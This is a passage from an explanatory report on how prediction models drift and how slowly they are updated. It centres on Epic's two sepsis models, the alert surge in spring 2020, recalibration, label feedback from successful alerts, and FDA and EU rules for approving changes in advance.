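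Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether code will run. Suppose a 1,000-token page contains the new function name five times, as one token each time, and an old model gives it a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The average log loss rises by 5 × ln(90)/1,000 = 0.0225, which raises perplexity by only 2.3%. Yet nearly all the code the model writes with this function will fail. Li and colleagues looked for accuracy-based tests instead, but the results were too noisy to be useful at this scale. Atreya and colleagues trained on code from before 2022 and after July 2024, but the two sets came from different projects, so they don't track how a library's interface changed.

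A quicker channel is enough for the renamed function. A programmer can add an instruction of about 30 tokens to use `read_table`, which costs about 0.03 cents per request at Astra's price. This becomes less attractive as changes accumulate, because 200 instructions of that length cost 6 cents per request and somebody has to remove the outdated ones. Retrieving the library's current documentation covers all the documented changes at once, provided the model consults it.

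The rename also makes the program stop with an error the first time it runs, so a coding agent can read the message, look up the function and correct the call within minutes. The reversed sorting order produces no error. A program that takes the first ten rows to find a shop's best-selling products will now return the worst-selling ones, and nothing prompts the programmer or the model to search the documentation until somebody notices the wrong results.

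## Hospital prediction models and the rules for changing them

A hospital may rely on the same prediction model for years, whereas developers of language models release a new one every few months. The best-documented case is a model from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals. The model warns staff about sepsis, in which an extreme reaction to an infection damages the organs. Doctors usually know within days whether a patient had sepsis, so labels are available quickly, but building a better model and getting hospitals to adopt it took years.

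### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic trained the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a logistic regression with fixed weights, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

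The table combines dates from *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Hospitals record the data for version 1 |
| 2018 | Epic releases version 1 |
| April 2020 | The University of Michigan pauses the alerts |
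| February 2021 | Epic starts work on version 2 |
| August 2022 | Epic releases version 2 to customers |
| November 2024 | The University of Michigan switches to version 2 |
| August 2025 | 95 organisations use version 2, and more than 100 still use version 1 |

Version 2 took 18 months to develop, and the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied then took 12 to 27 months to switch to it. If Michigan's version 2 was trained on data from pandemic patients, the update lag for the arrival of COVID-19 was about four years and eight months. For organisations still using version 1 in August 2025, the newest training data were almost ten years old.

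### A model that was weak from the start

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the alerts, or one in 38, concerned a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

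Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably has nothing to do with drift. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by recognising patients doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A later study removed this advantage by using only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model then did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

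These faults existed on the day of release. The training data were already three to six years old when Michigan tested the model, so drift may have made the faults worse, but nobody fitted a fresh model of the same kind for comparison. Later results suggest that the model got little worse as it aged further. Between 2023 and 2025, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems, including Michigan. The studies define sepsis differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a decline from 0.63.

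Differences between hospitals seem to have mattered more than differences between years. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

### The alerts of spring 2020

The clearest case of drift came with the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

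Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. Their absence explains less than half of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of them would have triggered one, 953 alerts a day would have equalled 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model wrongly flagged.

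The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show which of the two happened. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the Michigan alerts spurious and says that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. But viruses can cause sepsis too. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found viral sepsis in 28% of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals. In the first months of the pandemic, a third of the patients with viral sepsis died. Many alerts may therefore have correctly identified patients in danger. They were still of limited use, because hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

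The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained about the number of alerts, and a committee that oversees clinical AI decided to pause them. Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital decommissioned the model, but the pause was temporary. Version 1 was triggering alerts there again before version 2 replaced it.

The hospital lost little by switching off the model because the model was weak. At the rate measured in 2019, the hospital lost about four useful alerts a week and avoided about 150 others. A better model would be harder to switch off. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

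A sepsis model can keep working when a new disease appears. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model with five inputs: blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white blood cell count. Its developers used data from 2006 to 2008 and tested it from April 2009 to June 2010, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. It detected 76% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. H1N1 was probably a milder test, since it did not empty hospitals of their other patients.

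### When the hospital changes its records

Drift in a hospital can also come from changes in how staff record and test for illness. Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied this in *AI Gone Astray* (2022), using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Epic and another company, Dascena, kept their models secret, so the team built substitutes from the published lists of inputs and trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010. The table gives the substitutes' AUC on patients from that period and from later periods.

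| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
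| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

In October 2015, the hospital replaced the ninth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes with the tenth. A model trained on the old code for diabetes no longer found it in new records. Yang and colleagues call the switch a major cause of the decline, and the table supports this for the neural network, whose performance fell by 0.204 with the codes and 0.045 without them. But the performance of logistic regression fell by 0.08 with or without the codes. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, so the headline fall to 0.525 is weak evidence about that model.

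Something else must have made the logistic regression perform worse. Doctors took fewer samples for laboratory tests early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Sepsis-3, the usual definition of sepsis, requires orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a change in testing habits changes the labels even if patients are just as ill as before. Dascena's inputs, mostly vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, remained more reliable, perhaps because staff measure them in much the same way from year to year.

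Some changes of this kind can be handled more quickly than by retraining. A hospital knows in advance when it will adopt new codes, and engineers can translate them back into the old ones before they reach the model. Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining only where no direct translation exists.

### Ranking and calibration

A prediction model can have poor discrimination or poor calibration. Discrimination, measured by the AUC, is the model's ability to rank patients who fall ill above those who don't. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk each, about 100 of them should fall ill. If only 50 do, the model is badly calibrated, however well it ranks patients.

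Calibration tends to decay before discrimination does. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that discrimination stayed fairly stable, at an AUC of about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old average would overestimate the new one by 24%.

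Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001, British and Irish hospitals had a death rate of 4.1%, and the model predicted 5.6%. By 2011, the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%, but the predicted rate had risen to 7.6%. Surgeons were presumably operating on frailer patients with better results. The model could account for the frailty but not for the improvement in care.

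No type of model reliably stays calibrated over time. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found that random forests and neural networks kept their calibration better than most regressions. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result, in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients while tree-based models gave risks that were too extreme. Both findings may hold for their own tasks, because average risks that are too high are a different fault from individual risks that are too extreme.

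Poor calibration does harm only when it changes a decision. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUC stayed stable over time, but the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models sometimes shifted. This shift did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness, measured by weighing the cases they caught against the false alarms.

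### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without refitting the model. It works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing a moves all risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Engineers fit both to recent patients. EuroSCORE's average prediction in 2011 was 7.6%, against 2.8% actual deaths, so its odds were nearly three times what they should have been. With b = 1, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.35. This lowers a predicted risk of 20% to roughly 8%, which could easily determine whether a surgeon offers the operation.

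This takes few labels, because the margin of error on a 2.8% death rate across 2,000 recent operations is about 0.7 points, far smaller than the 4.8-point gap. Refitting a model with dozens of inputs would need many more deaths than the 56 among those operations.

Recalibration leaves the order of the patients unchanged as long as b is positive, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibrating the kidney-injury models would have recovered much of what they lost, since they still ranked patients about as well as before. Recalibration could have done almost nothing for Epic's version 1, because recalibrating a score that only triggers an alert has the same effect as moving the threshold, and every threshold for version 1 either missed too many cases or raised too many false alarms.

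Refitting is necessary when the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome changes. Davis found that the kidney-injury models diverged in periods when this happened, so the same correction would not have suited them all. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to update models when performance changes rapidly, instead of only once or twice a year.

### Fitting the model to each hospital

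Version 2 of Epic's model is a set of decision trees that the hospital adjusts to its own past patients before use. Its labels are based on the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits, starting on the day each health system introduced it.

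| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse everywhere. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This comparison comes close to measuring excess error, but it can't show how much of the gain came from fresher data, because Epic had also changed the type of model, the labels and the inputs.

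It is also unclear how much the local fitting contributed, since all four health systems did it, leaving no unfitted version 2 for comparison. But the third column shows why a hospital has to test the model itself. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have missed many more cases.

Better predictions do not guarantee that fewer patients die. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts of various kinds. The evidence for kidney injury is thinner. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, an October 2026 review, finds limited evidence of benefit to patients, as did an earlier review.

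### How a successful alert spoils the next model's labels

If an alert works, doctors treat the patient early and the illness never develops. The hospital's records then show a patient with alarming measurements who turned out to be fine. The next model trained on those records learns to predict low risk from such measurements.

Suppose that 100 patients have very low blood pressure, and that 40 of them will deteriorate without early treatment. The hospital alerts doctors when the predicted risk is at least 10%. The first model flags all 100 patients, and early treatment prevents all but four of the deteriorations. A second model, trained on these records, puts the risk at 4% and raises no alerts, so 40 patients deteriorate. A third model, trained on those cases, raises alerts again.

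Thus, 36 preventable cases occur under every second model. The models alternate in the same way as the navigation app described earlier. More frequent retraining makes them alternate faster, but it does not reduce the average harm.

The example assumes an extremely effective alert. If early treatment lowered the risk by only 19%, the reduction in deaths in the pooled studies, the second model would learn a risk of 32% instead of 40% and still raise the alert. With today's sepsis alerts, the damage is more likely to be a gradual loss of calibration than a complete reversal, but it will grow as the alerts get better.

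Sepsis labels can also err in the other direction. Because Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, an alert that prompts these orders can turn a doubtful case into a positive label, which makes the model appear to have been right. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's results. They are somewhat reassured that the number of sepsis cases did not change after the switch, but it could also have stayed the same if the alerts prevented some cases and prompted orders that added others. Version 1's alerts may also have shaped the past labels that each hospital used to adjust version 2.

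Engineers can add the treatment to the model's inputs so that it learns separate risks for patients with and without early care. This works only if some similar patients went untreated. The shop in the first section had the same problem with blocked payments and solved it by letting a few through at random. A hospital can't ethically withhold an alert it knows is useful, but a randomised trial is justified while nobody knows whether the alert helps. The trial's control group supplies labels that no alert has influenced.

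Trials are expensive, and a new model may replace the old one before a trial ends. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes lowering the cost by reusing data from earlier trials. If both models would flag the same patient, for example, that patient's result in a trial of the old model is also evidence about the new one.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

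Software that counts as a medical device in the US needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant change normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer ask for permission once, before it knows what the updated model will look like. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. A plan for an invented sepsis model could contain the following:

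1. A description of the planned changes: every year, the manufacturer refits the model to each hospital's latest three years of data, with the same inputs and for the same purpose.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing them: the new model replaces the old one only if it ranks the latest three months of patients at least as well and its average predicted risk is within a tenth of the actual rate.
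3. An assessment of their impact: the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, such as labels that earlier alerts have distorted, and explains how the tests would reveal it.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without further submissions. This applies to all three main routes to market, including the one for the riskiest devices. The exemption covers only the changes described, so a plan for refitting a sepsis model would not allow the manufacturer to sell the model as a predictor of kidney injury. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

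The FDA issued the first final version of the guidance in December 2024 and the current one in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the most noteworthy difference between the 2024 version and the earlier draft was the title, which extended the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, changes to a system that continues to learn in use will be exempt if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The American plan covers any change it describes, including a yearly refit done in the manufacturer's own offices. It is less clear whether a model updated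 that way "continues to learn" in the European sense.

Advance approval suits foreseeable changes, such as a yearly refit or a new set of diagnosis codes. It would have been less useful in March 2020, when nobody had written a plan for a new virus and there were hardly any labels to learn from. The quick remedy was to switch off the alerts, which the hospital did on its own.

### How long should validation take?

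One reason to take time over an update is that ordinary clinical drift is slow. The rate of kidney injury fell by 1.5 percentage points in nine years, so six months of extra testing would add less than 0.1 point to the average error, while a bad update could do far more damage. Hospitals also tend to test too little. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them themselves, and version 1 spread to hundreds of hospitals before an independent study showed how poor it was.

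However, a slow process also keeps bad models in use longer. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year and sets its model's threshold to catch 600 of them. If 7% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff have to examine about 8,600 patients a year. If a new version catches the same 600 cases but 13% of the patients it flags have sepsis, they examine about 4,600. Each month of delay then means about 330 unnecessary examinations, and a delay of 27 months, as at Michigan, adds up to about 8,900.

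A useful local test can take much less than 27 months. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 336 a month. One month's cases are enough to measure the share a threshold catches to within about five percentage points, and to show that 14 is a better threshold than 35. For a large hospital, running a new model silently for a month or two is therefore worth the extra false alarms from the old one. The bank's four weeks of validation are harder to justify because its old and new models differed so little.

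A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need almost three years to reach the same precision, which is longer than Epic took to build the new model. The hospital's patients would have the old model during that time. The hospital could instead test the new model on past records, which takes days, although the old model's alerts may have influenced those records. It could also pool its results with those of similar hospitals.
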